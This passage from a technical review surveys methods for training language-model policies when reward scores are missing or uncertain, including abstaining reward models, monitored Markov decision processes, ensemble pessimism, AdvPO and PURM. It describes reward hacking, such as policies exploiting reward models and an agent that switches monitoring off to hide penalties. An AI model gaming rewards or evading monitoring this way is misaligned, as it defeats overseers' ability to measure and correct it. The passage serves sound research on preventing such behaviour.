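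Their training runs showed both effects. A Llama model that had answered 19% of the maths test questions correctly began expressing uncertainty 100% of the time when the payoff was 0.5 or more. A Qwen model that had answered 75% correctly continued to express uncertainty close to 0% of the time.

The proposed remedy, UCPO, standardizes scores over the right and wrong answers only, much like masking with a baseline from real scores. It then gives each uncertain response a right answer's advantage multiplied by a factor that depends on the shares of right, wrong and uncertain responses in the group. After this training, an average of 28% of the Llama model's answers on the maths tests were right, excluding uncertain responses, compared with 22% to 25% for the two higher fixed rewards.

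Adjusting the abstention reward for each prompt creates a different problem if the group's mean and standard deviation include that reward, because it can shrink the advantage of a correct answer. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewards correct answers with +1, wrong ones with −1 and abstentions with 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempted answers that were correct. In a group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, the abstention reward is 0.5 instead of the usual 0. This raises the group's mean from −0.25 to 0 and its standard deviation from 0.66 to 0.79. The correct answer's advantage then falls from 1.89 to 1.26, so the update reinforces it less.

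TIAR avoids this by standardizing with the usual rewards and then adding 1 − 2p to the abstentions' advantages. In a small test, the coupled version lowered accuracy by 0.76 percentage points compared with the usual rewards, while TIAR roughly preserved it. The benefit is uncertain, because TIAR's abstentions were better on only 17 of 31 datasets and each method had one training run. But whatever the fill-in value, a developer can reward or penalize a missing score without changing the other advantages by adding the adjustment after standardizing.

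A fixed payoff can also trap a policy. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analyse a rule that pays +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. By Chow's rule, the policy should answer when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). In their model, the policy answers with probability σ(v), where v is a learned number, and the reward gradient with respect to v is proportional to σ′(v), the slope of σ. As the policy answers less often, this slope vanishes. The gradient of the KL penalty is

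σ′(v) · (v − v₀),

where v₀ is the starting value, so the pull toward the starting policy vanishes too. At v = 0 the slope is 0.25, and at v = −5, where the policy answers 0.7% of the time, it is 0.007.

The total penalty for never answering is also small. If the starting policy answers 88% of questions, a policy that never answers has a KL divergence from it of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, that subtracts only about 0.02 from the reward.

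The collapse occurs only if answering every question loses reward on average and different prompts share a limited set of parameters. A policy with a separate v for every prompt would keep answering the questions it knows. Under the paper's "collapse law", the average reward rises toward zero roughly as −1/t, where t is training time, so reward improves even as the policy stops answering. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model stopped answering within ten optimizer steps, even on questions it could still solve.

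GRPO also changes the rule for when to answer. Once answers are so rare that a group of G responses contains only one, that answer's advantage is +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. For G = 8 this is ±2.65, whether the penalty λ for a wrong answer is 1 or 4.5. With λ = 4.5, the policy should answer only when its confidence is above 82%, but in these groups the update favors answering above 50%.

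Bottman and Oblomkov tested, in seven conditions, the prediction that a policy keeps attempting the harder option if its expected reward exceeds the guaranteed reward. No run above that threshold collapsed. Just below it, the outcome depended on whether the policy improved quickly enough. In one setting, where attempts were initially worth 95% of the guaranteed reward, all four runs that rewarded real success recovered, while all runs that gave random rewards with the same initial average collapsed. A fill-in value slightly above the policy's average score could therefore do lasting damage early in training, even if a better policy would later have scored higher than that value.

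These results only partly apply to a reward model that abstains. "I don't know" is a short phrase that works on every prompt, while a policy would first have to discover how to trigger an unfamiliarity detector. That may not be hard, since the false alarms that Feng and colleagues found on Swahili text suggest that switching languages might be enough. A developer can watch for this by tracking the abstention rate, and can reduce the incentive by tying the fill-in value to the average of each group's real scores.

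### Weighting scores by their reliability

The optimizer can give uncertain scores less weight instead of dropping them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, UARM. Its reward model predicts quantiles of the reward a response would receive, such as the value that 90% of ratings fall below. For that quantile, the training loss penalizes an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction. UARM uses the predicted median as the score.

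The K + 1 predicted quantiles divide the range of rewards into K slices of equal probability. For each held-out response with a known reward, the method counts how many adjacent slices it needs to include that reward, always taking the narrowest block of each size. It then chooses m so that m slices are enough for about 90% of these responses, using the same ranking rule as other conformal methods. The interval for a new response is its narrowest block of m adjacent slices, so it is wide where the predicted rewards are spread out.

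During policy training, UARM converts the width φᵢ of each interval into a noise variance:

nᵢ = (φᵢ / z)², with z = 1.645 for 90% intervals.

It subtracts the average noise n̄ from the variance v of the group's scores to estimate how much of the variation is real:

s = max(0, v − n̄) + a small constant.

The advantage of response i is then

Aᵢ = [s / (s + nᵢ)] · (rᵢ − μ) / √s,

where μ is the ordinary mean of the group. The factor in square brackets is the reliability weight. It is close to 1 for a narrow interval and close to 0 for a very wide one. The conversion to noise is harsher than the paper's assumption of normally distributed errors implies. A 90% interval of a normal distribution is 2z standard deviations wide, so dividing the whole width by z makes the variance four times too large.

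The paper illustrates the method with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group averages 9, so plain GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66. UARM gives the long answer a wide interval and a weight near zero.

Setting the long answer's weight to zero stops it from affecting its own probability, but its score still counts toward the mean. The good answer scores below that mean of 9, so its advantage stays negative. Excluding the long answer's score would lower the mean to 5.33, well below the good answer's score.

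The formula can even push the good answer's advantage further below zero. If the other three intervals are so narrow that their noise is negligible, a noise variance of 120 for the long answer gives it a weight of about 0.1 and cuts its advantage from 1.66 to 0.31. But it also lowers s, and dividing by the smaller √s moves the good answer's advantage from −0.15 to −0.27. Once the long answer's noise variance passes about 176, the estimated real variation is zero and the whole group has almost no effect on the policy.

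Applying the weights to the mean as well would fix the sign of the good answer's advantage. With a weight of 0.1 for the long answer and 1 for each of the others, the mean is 5.8 and the advantage is positive. The pairwise comparisons in Range-GRPO have a similar effect.

The experiments test reward prediction and include no policy training, although the abstract reports less reward hacking and better alignment. They compare UARM with other uncertainty methods on three datasets of rated responses. Each method selects the half of the test responses it is most certain about and is scored by R², the share of the variation in those responses' true ratings that its predictions explain. UARM had the highest R² on each dataset: 0.543 on HelpSteer, 0.794 on UltraFeedback and 0.985 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best alternatives reached 0.527, 0.770 and 0.955, and an ordinary model evaluated on a random half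 reached 0.357, 0.563 and 0.850. R² depends on the accuracy of the scores as well as the uncertainty estimates, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from the intervals.

It is also unclear whether the intervals would be wide on unfamiliar responses. Their width, like the standard deviation that URM predicts, partly reflects disagreement among raters and may be too small on responses unlike the training data. Pan, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a large shift during policy training may make the intervals less reliable. A separate distance check could detect some of these responses and mask them before the group's mean is computed.

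## Learning when some rewards are never seen

Masking and fill-in values deal with one response at a time. Many agents take a long sequence of actions, some of which affect whether they see a reward at all. A household robot, for example, may get feedback only when its owner is home. If it spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, but the spill is just as bad.

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical framework for learning when some rewards are hidden, in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. They also write ⊥ for a reward the agent can't see, and ask when the agent can still learn the best behaviour.

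### The task and its monitor

In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1.

A monitored process has two parts. The environment has states sᵉ, actions aᵉ and a reward rᵉ for the task itself. The monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward. It has its own states sᵐ (such as whether the owner is home), its own actions aᵐ (such as requesting feedback) and its own reward rᵐ, which is usually a cost. The agent always sees rᵐ, but for the task it sees either rᵉ or ⊥. Its goal is to maximize

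E[Σₜ γᵗ (rᵉₜ + rᵐₜ)].

The true rᵉ counts in this sum even at steps where the agent sees ⊥.

Filling in zero can do more damage here than on a single response, because the agent may be able to choose when the reward is missing. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three places in a row, A, B and C. Moving between A and B gives −10 in one direction and +2 in the other. Moving between B and C gives +1 in one direction and −1 in the other. Monitoring is free and optional. The best plan is to go back and forth between B and C, for a total of 0. But an agent that counts ⊥ as 0 can switch monitoring off for the −10 and on for the +2. A round trip between A and B then appears to earn +2, but actually earns −8.

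### Filling in, ignoring or predicting the missing reward

Parisi and colleagues compared several treatments of ⊥ on a grid of nine cells. The goal gave +1, some cells gave −10, and monitoring a step to see its reward gave −0.2. The best policy reaches the goal without entering a −10 cell or monitoring any step. Each treatment led to the same policy in all 100 training runs.

When a missing reward (⊥) counted as 0, the agent walked over the penalty cells with monitoring off and took the deduction from its reward for monitoring only on the step that reached the goal. Other fixed values for ⊥ also worked badly. A second agent skipped the update whenever the reward was missing. It learned nothing about unmonitored actions, so it relied on monitored ones and took the deduction at every step. In a version where a button switched monitoring on and off, this agent moved at random whenever monitoring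 was off.

The method that worked learned a reward model from the rewards the agent saw and used the model's predictions in every update. The model's only inputs were the environment's state and action, so once the agent had seen that a cell gave −10, it used the same value when monitoring was off. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds an optimal policy if the process is finite, the agent can keep reaching every state, it can eventually observe every reward, and every reward it sees is the true one.

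Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, repeated the comparison with neural networks instead of tables, on a task with far too many states to list. A simulated robot moves around a 10 × 10 grid with eight plants. It earns +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. Plants dry out at random, and an episode lasts 100 steps. At each step the robot can see its reward for a penalty of 0.2. Each method had ten training runs with different random seeds.

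The robot with a learned reward model did best. It soon stopped requesting monitoring and came close to the best possible return, because it could use predicted rewards without incurring the monitoring penalty. According to the paper, the robot that treated ⊥ as zero requested monitoring constantly, and the robot that ignored unobserved samples requested it whenever it watered.

The paper may have swapped these two descriptions. If ⊥ counts as zero, watering a dry plant appears to earn 0.8 with monitoring and 0 without it, while walking earns −0.2 with monitoring and 0 without it. The robot should therefore request monitoring only when it waters. Ignoring unobserved samples should instead lead to constant requests, as it did on the nine-cell grid. The tables in the final version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), are consistent with a swap. The area under the training curve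 was 20.0 for the reward model, 14.3 for counting ⊥ as zero and −1.0 for ignoring unobserved samples. Constant monitoring lowers discounted reward by about 12.7 per episode, so the method that scored −1.0 is more likely to be the one that requested it constantly. Whether or not the descriptions were swapped, both simple treatments taught the robot to keep requesting monitoring when it no longer needed the information.

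### Rewards that no action can reveal

The proof by Parisi and colleagues requires that the agent can eventually see every reward. If some rewards always stay hidden, two processes that differ only in those rewards look identical to the agent, however long it explores. A process is solvable if a single policy is optimal in every process that the agent cannot tell apart from it, and unsolvable otherwise. If the agent never sees any reward for the task, it can learn nothing about which behaviour is good.

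An unsolvable process needs a different standard of success. The minimax-optimal policy is the one with the best result in the worst case:

max over policies π of min over M′ of E[Σₜ γᵗ (rᵉₜ + rᵐₜ)],

where M′ ranges over all the processes that the agent can't distinguish from the real one. In practice, this means giving every permanently hidden reward its lowest possible value, r_min, and then finding the optimal policy. If the agent can eventually observe every reward, the minimax-optimal policy is simply the optimal one.

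*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the drawback of assuming the worst about unseen rewards with an agent that can go in three directions. Right leads to a snake and up leads to gold. Left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. The minimax-optimal policy is to assume a snake and take the gold, even if the treasure is there.

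Their later experiments use values of −10 for the snake, 0.1 for the gold and 1 for the treasure. An agent that takes the gold gives up 0.9 if the treasure is on the left, and ends up 10.1 better off if the snake is. If the treasure has probability p, going left is worth 11p − 10 on average, which is more than the gold when p is above about 92%. An agent following the minimax rule takes the gold even when p is 99%, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

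The rule also needs a value for r_min. An LLM judge that grades from 0 to 9 has a natural minimum, but a Bradley–Terry score has none, so a developer would have to choose one. The chosen minimum is itself a fill-in value, and it determines how much reward the policy will give up to avoid an unscored response.

### Monitored MBIE-EB

To learn a minimax-optimal policy, an agent must find out which rewards are permanently hidden and which are only hard to observe. Agents usually explore optimistically, assuming that unfamiliar actions are good and trying them. Normally, if the reward is lower than expected, the agent lowers its estimate.

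An unseen reward, written ⊥, never lowers the agent's estimate. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin close to the agent and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent expects the same high reward from both coins, so it takes the closer one and skips the button. It then sees ⊥, so its estimates don't change and it makes the same choice every time.

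Kazemipour and colleagues combine optimism with pessimism in their algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB. It extends model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus (MBIE-EB), in which the agent estimates the rewards and transitions, adds a bonus for anything it has rarely tried, and plans with the result. Monitored MBIE-EB has three parts.

The first part gives each unknown its own bonus. The agent plans with the reward

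R̄ᵉ + R̄ᵐ + βᵉ/√N(sᵉ, aᵉ) + βᵐ/√N(sᵐ, aᵐ) + β/√N(s, a),

where R̄ᵉ and R̄ᵐ are average observed rewards, N is a count, the β's are constants, and s and a combine the environment and the monitor. The last three terms cover uncertainty about the task's reward, the monitor's reward and the transitions. The count N(sᵉ, aᵉ) goes up only when the agent actually sees the task's reward. If that reward is permanently hidden, the count stays at zero and the bonus never shrinks, so this formula alone would send the agent back to the same place forever.

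The second part therefore replaces R̄ᵉ and its bonus with r_min wherever N(sᵉ, aᵉ) is zero. This stops the endless visits but also discourages the agent from trying actions whose rewards it could have seen with a little more effort.

The third part sets some episodes aside for observation. In these episodes the agent plans with an artificial reward for seeing task rewards it has never seen before. After n failed attempts to see a particular reward, the main term is an upper confidence limit on the chance that another attempt will succeed:

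1 − e^(−c/n), where c is a constant.

With c = 3, this limit is 0.95 after one failed attempt, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the agent's effort starts high and gradually falls toward zero. In the experiments, the number of observation episodes grew only logarithmically with the total number of episodes, so the agent spent most of its time on the task.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove a finite-sample guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value at all but roughly

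|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the maximum episode length. ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If a monitor reveals rewards 5% of the time instead of always, the bound becomes 20 times larger. In a simpler setting, they show that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ρ. As a practical estimate the bound is far too loose, since (1 − γ)⁵ alone contributes a factor of ten billion when γ = 0.99.

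They tested the algorithm on a grid with gold, a treasure, a snake and several cells whose rewards were always hidden. Over 30 runs, it learned to reach the treasure and avoid the hidden cells, even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. An earlier method by Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling kept visiting the hidden cells because nothing corrected its random initial guesses about them. The new algorithm did better on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about as well on the other five.

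The hidden cells in this test did contain −10, so pessimism was the right assumption. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that the earlier method can also learn to avoid such cells if its initial guesses are pessimistic. A larger obstacle for language models is that the algorithm counts visits to each state and action. A policy rarely generates the same long response twice, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1.

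### Guessing hidden rewards from similar ones

Neural networks don't need counts because they generalize from one situation to similar ones. In a second experiment, Mohammedalamen and Bowling monitored only the left half of the plant room, and the robot could not request monitoring anywhere else. This process is formally unsolvable, because the robot can never rule out that watering plants on the right is harmful. A minimax-optimal robot would assume the worst reward for any action there and stay out. The robot with a learned reward model watered plants in both halves about equally well. The model's squared error in the unmonitored half was 1.004 times its squared error in the monitored half.

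The generalization worked because the plants on the right were the same kind as those on the left. Next, the researchers added cacti to the right half, where watering a cactus gave an unseen reward of −1. The input to the network marked cacti differently from plants, but the robot watered them about as often as the plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralization and measure it by the same ratio of errors, which rose to about two billion. The size of the ratio is not very informative, because it divides by the error on monitored plants, which was almost zero. When ⊥ was treated as zero, the robot failed in the opposite way, watering neither cacti nor plants in the right half.

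The cactus task is a closer match than the half-monitored room to a reward model that abstains on unfamiliar responses. In the room, a reward was missing because of where the robot stood, and the model had plenty of data on similar plants. A reward model abstains because it has too little data on similar responses, so filling in the missing reward with its own prediction would undo the abstention.

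### Optimizing for the worst k of N models

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then tried a more cautious way to use predictions, based on a method called k-of-N optimization. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, had combined this method with an ensemble of reward models. At each iteration, the algorithm

1. draws N reward models from the ensemble,
2. evaluates the current policy under each of them,
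3. keeps the k models that give the lowest values, and
4. changes the policy to do better on average under those k.

The policy optimizes for the average model when k = N, and comes close to optimizing for the worst case when k = 1 and N is large. In between, the objective approximates conditional value at risk, the average outcome in the worst k/N of cases.

Suppose ten models predict these rewards for watering an unfamiliar plant: 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0, −0.4 and −0.5. Their average is 0.5, so a 10-of-10 policy waters the plant. The average of the lowest five is −0.04 and the lowest is −0.5, so the 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 policies do nothing, which earns a reward of 0. On a familiar plant, where all ten models predict about 1, all three policies water the plant.

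In the 2021 study, an agent learned to name handwritten digits. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or it could choose an eleventh action, "ask for help", that always gave a reward of 0.25. After training only on digits, it was tested on pictures of clothing. A policy that used a single network asked for help on less than 2% of these pictures. A 1-of-20 policy computed separately for each picture asked for help on 89% of them, but on only 2% of new digits. The agent had not been told that asking for help was safe. The networks predicted similar rewards for that action because its reward never varied, while their predictions for the other actions differed.

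The result depended heavily on how the algorithm chose the worst model. When it optimized one policy for all the clothing pictures, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help only 29% of the time. A model that gives the lowest value on average over thousands of pictures may still be optimistic about many of them. This suggests picking the worst models separately for each response rather than once per batch.

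In the plant version, the monitored half contained plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also contained new kinds of plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models on the monitored half. The table shows how many times each policy watered per episode, averaged over 30 runs. The last two rows are the new kinds that the single-model policy watered most.

| Plants | One reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
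|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New kind, coded as the opposite of a cactus | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New kind, with features of both plant and cactus | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The single model treated the opposite of a cactus as a kind of super-plant. Most of the improvement on that kind came from averaging many models, which cut watering from 4.01 to 1.23 without any pessimism, though the 4.01 is very uncertain (95% interval 0.81 to 8.02). Pessimism had a smaller but clearer effect, with the change from 10-of-10 to 1-of-10 reducing watering of that kind by 39% and of ordinary plants by about 12%.

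The experiment counts less watering of new plants as success, whether or not those plants needed water. Like any method based on disagreement between models, k-of-N optimization fails when all the models make the same mistake.

### When the visible rewards are wrong

All the work described here on monitored processes assumes a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or ⊥. A reward model that can abstain may still return a wrong score. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave untruthful rewards to future work. Parisi and colleagues suggest that truthfulness may not always be necessary, since certain changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged, but there is no reason to expect a reward model's errors to be changes of that kind.

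The guarantees no longer hold if the monitor is not truthful. Suppose it always adds an error b to a certain reward. After many observations, the agent's average settles at the true reward plus b, and its exploration bonus shrinks toward zero even though the average is wrong. Further observations of the same kind cannot correct the error.

Pessimism about missing scores can make the ranking of responses worse. For example, an LLM judge might grade three responses on a scale from 0 to 9. The first is familiar and gets a correct grade of 6. The second exploits the judge without triggering an abstention and gets an 8, although it deserves a 2. The judge abstains on the third, which deserves a 9. A minimax policy treats the missing grade as 0 and ranks the responses second, first, third, the reverse of their true order.

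One way to relax the assumption is to let the worst case include errors in the scores the agent sees. If each score r̂ could be wrong by up to e, the minimax policy would use r̂ − e for scored responses and r_min for unscored ones. If e were the same for every response, the scored responses would keep their order, so the exploit would still beat the correctly graded answer. To reverse their order in the example, e would have to be more than 2 points larger for the exploit than for the correctly graded answer.

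## Lowering the reward where the evaluator is uncertain

A margin for error is useful only if it is larger where a score is less reliable. Ensembles can supply such a margin because their members disagree more about some responses than others. A developer can subtract a penalty from the score that grows with the disagreement, then train the policy on the reduced score. The optimizer then gets a number for every response, so it never has to handle ⊥.

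### Rules for combining an ensemble's scores

Suppose five reward models score one response 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all give a more familiar response a 1. Which response the policy should prefer depends on how the developer combines the scores r₁, …, r_K. Three common rules are

- the mean, r̄ = (1/K) · Σₖ rₖ,
- the worst case, minₖ rₖ,
- the variance penalty, r̄ − λs², where s² is the variance of the scores and λ sets the strength.

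The entropic rule is less common:

−β · log((1/K) · Σₖ exp(−rₖ/β)).

The exponential gives low scores more weight than high ones, and a smaller β makes the difference greater.

The disputed response has a mean of 2, a minimum of −2 and a sample variance of (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 16)/4 = 5. In the table, λ = 1/(2β), which makes the variance penalty comparable to the entropic rule.

| Rule | Disputed response | Familiar response |
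|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1 |
| Worst case | −2 | 1 |
| Variance penalty, β = 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Entropic, β = 1 | −0.42 | 1 |
| Variance penalty, β = 0.25 | −8 | 1 |
| Entropic, β = 0.25 | −1.6 | 1 |

Only the mean prefers the disputed response. The −8 is strange because it is 6 points below the lowest score any member gave. The entropic rule can't go below the lowest score, because its value always lies between that score and the mean. But with β above about 2.6, it prefers the disputed response too.

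### One derivation for all four rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all four rules from one problem. They treat the ensemble's scores as a probability distribution p over the true reward. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a distribution Q that makes the response look worse, but pays for moving away from p:

min over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

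The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescale. Substituting this back gives the entropic rule. In the example with β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of −2 from 20% to 97%. The expected reward drops from 2 to −1.87, and adding the penalty of 1.45 for changing the probabilities gives −0.42.

If β is very large, changing p costs too much and the result is the mean. As β approaches 0, changes become free, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the result is the worst case. In between, the rule can be expanded as

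r̄ − s²/(2β) + terms for skew and heavy tails.

These extra terms are zero for a normal distribution, so the variance penalty is exact in that case. But five scores have a lowest value, which a normal distribution does not, and in the example the penalized reward falls below every member's score once β is less than 0.625.

Despite this flaw, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because skew and tails are hard to estimate from a few scores. But variance is also hard to estimate from so few scores, and with five members the estimate's typical relative error is about 71%.

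They also suggest using the KL penalty's coefficient as β, which would leave no separate λ to tune, although they note that β and the coefficient need not match. In practice, this could make the penalty on uncertainty severe. A KL coefficient of 0.01 would give λ = 50, while the first experiments with this rule on language models used values such as 0.1 and 0.5. The right λ also depends on the reward model's scale, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

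### The first experiments on language models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, was the first paper to test whether ensembles reduce overoptimization in language models. It followed the gold-and-proxy design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. A 1.4-billion-parameter model generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model selected the better one. In one version of the data, the researchers reversed 25% of these choices to imitate disagreement among people.

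They then trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons. The proxies each had 44 million parameters in the main experiments and differed only in the random seed, which set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data.

The simplest test was best-of-n selection, in which a fixed policy generates n responses to a prompt and returns the highest-scoring one, with n up to 12,500. With clean labels, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models. All three rules achieved gains of this size, so having five models seems to have mattered more than pessimism. With noisy labels, the improvement over single models reached about 75%, and pessimism did matter, because the mean overoptimized and the other two rules did not.

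PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without notably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the coefficient had to be 0.2, and the policy improved much less. Pessimism about rewards therefore allowed a KL penalty one-twentieth as strong, but some penalty was still needed. One likely reason is that the five models share some errors, which no way of combining their scores can reveal.

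Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement among the reward models during PPO. When the policy trained on the mean score of noisy reward models, the variance of their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it rose by only about 20%. The penalty kept the policy away from responses with high disagreement, as intended, although the gold score is better evidence that this was useful.

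Most of the tested values of λ worked well, and using five reward models instead of four brought little improvement. The pessimistic rules still helped when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. But all the tests used one collection of instructions, and the gold model was itself a learned evaluator.

### AdvPO: one worst case for all responses

The variance penalty treats each response separately. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, describes a method called AdvPO that instead looks for a single worst-case reward model for all the policy's responses together.

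AdvPO keeps the reward model's embedding e fixed and varies only the weights θ of the last layer. It considers every θ that is close enough to the learned weights θ̂:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ − θ̂) ≤ b².

M summarizes the embeddings in the training data, as in the section on distance, and b sets how far the weights may move. Among these weights, AdvPO finds those that make the policy's responses look worst relative to a set of reference responses, and then improves the policy under them. The references can be good human answers or the starting policy's own responses. This search has an exact solution, so the policy can maximize

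(its average score) − (the references' average score) − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

minus the usual KL penalty. Here g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the references.

Suppose M is the identity matrix, b = 1 and the references have an average embedding of (1, 0). The policy gives responses at (1, 2) and (1, −2) equally often. Each response has an uncertainty of √5, or about 2.24, on its own. But an error in the second weight that overrates one response underrates the other by the same amount, so the two errors cancel in the average. As a result, g is (0, 0) and AdvPO's penalty is zero.

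Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. They argue that too much pessimism can hide the direction in which the policy should improve. But AdvPO protects less well against individual exploits, because it penalizes a response according to how far it lies in a direction in which the policy's average has already moved away from the references. A rare exploit in a new direction can go unpenalized until it becomes common enough to shift that average. The cautious digit classifier had a similar weakness when it used one worst-case model for thousands of pictures.

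In a gold-and-proxy test with models of 13 and 7 billion parameters, PPO's gold score rose and then fell, while AdvPO's stayed high. The researchers then trained policies on human preferences and had GPT-4 and people compare the policies' responses. The table gives AdvPO's wins, ties and losses as percentages.

| Opponent | Dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
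| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Separate penalties, same uncertainty estimate | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Separate penalties, three 3-billion-parameter reward models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries seems to come from that task's high-quality references, since its lead over PPO shrank from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO used them too. AdvPO also beat separate penalties that used the same uncertainty estimate but were more pessimistic. Those penalties still beat plain PPO by 20 points on summaries and 6.5 on dialogue, so even the stronger pessimism helped in these tests.

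### PURM: uncertainty from a single reward model

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a single reward model, PURM, to output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. To predict which of two responses people prefer, PURM averages the Bradley–Terry probability over a normal distribution of score differences with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². If both standard deviations are 0, a response whose mean is 2 points higher has an 88% chance of being preferred. If both are 2, the chance drops to about 73%. Increasing σ can therefore reduce PURM's loss on a pair that it ranks incorrectly.

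The penalty does not use σ directly. For each new response, PURM measures how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of recent responses. The overlap of two normal distributions is

√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))),

which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The average overlap is the uncertainty u, and the policy receives μ − λu. The reasoning is that a score says little if the reward model can't clearly separate it from other scores.

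With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate peaked around step 600 and then declined. With PURM, the win rate improved for longer and reached a higher peak than with any other method tested, including five-model ensembles that used the mean, the worst case or the variance penalty. PURM was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary model on RewardBench, at 84.2% compared with 82.9%. Averaging five models gave 84.8% but took five times the computation.

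PURM's uncertainty responds to unfamiliar inputs. It was higher on maths, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat, while the spread of the ensemble's scores was about the same on all of them. But PURM's uncertainty also responds to disagreement among labels. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, the uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell. The penalty would therefore also lower the reward on contested questions.

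Using overlap can also make the penalty too small for responses with very high scores. Suppose all recent responses have μ = 0 and σ = 1. Another response with the same values overlaps with them completely, so u = 1. A response with μ = 4 and σ = 1 has u = 0.14, and no value of σ can raise its u above about 0.54. It therefore counts as more certain and gets a smaller penalty, even if its high score comes from exploiting the reward model. The effect may be limited in practice, because the comparison uses recent responses, whose scores rise along with the policy's.

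### Penalizing what a predictor cannot reproduce

Some reinforcement learning agents use a curiosity bonus to encourage exploration. They train a network to predict features of each situation and earn the bonus where its prediction is poor, since a large error suggests that the situation is new. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead subtracts the prediction error from the reward.

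Their method takes the hidden state h(x, y) from one layer of a frozen reward model and trains a small network P to reproduce it from the prompt and response. The training data are responses sampled from the policy, so the method needs prompts but no new labels. The adjusted score is

r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − h(x, y)‖².

P's error in imitating the reward model should be small on typical responses and large on unusual ones. When P was trained to imitate a randomly initialized network instead, the best accuracy with 512 samples fell from 81.0% to 74.9%.

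Yu and colleagues tested the method on best-of-N selection with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained P only on questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They tested it on new GSM8K questions, the harder maths problems of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best N for each method and then at N = 512.

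| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
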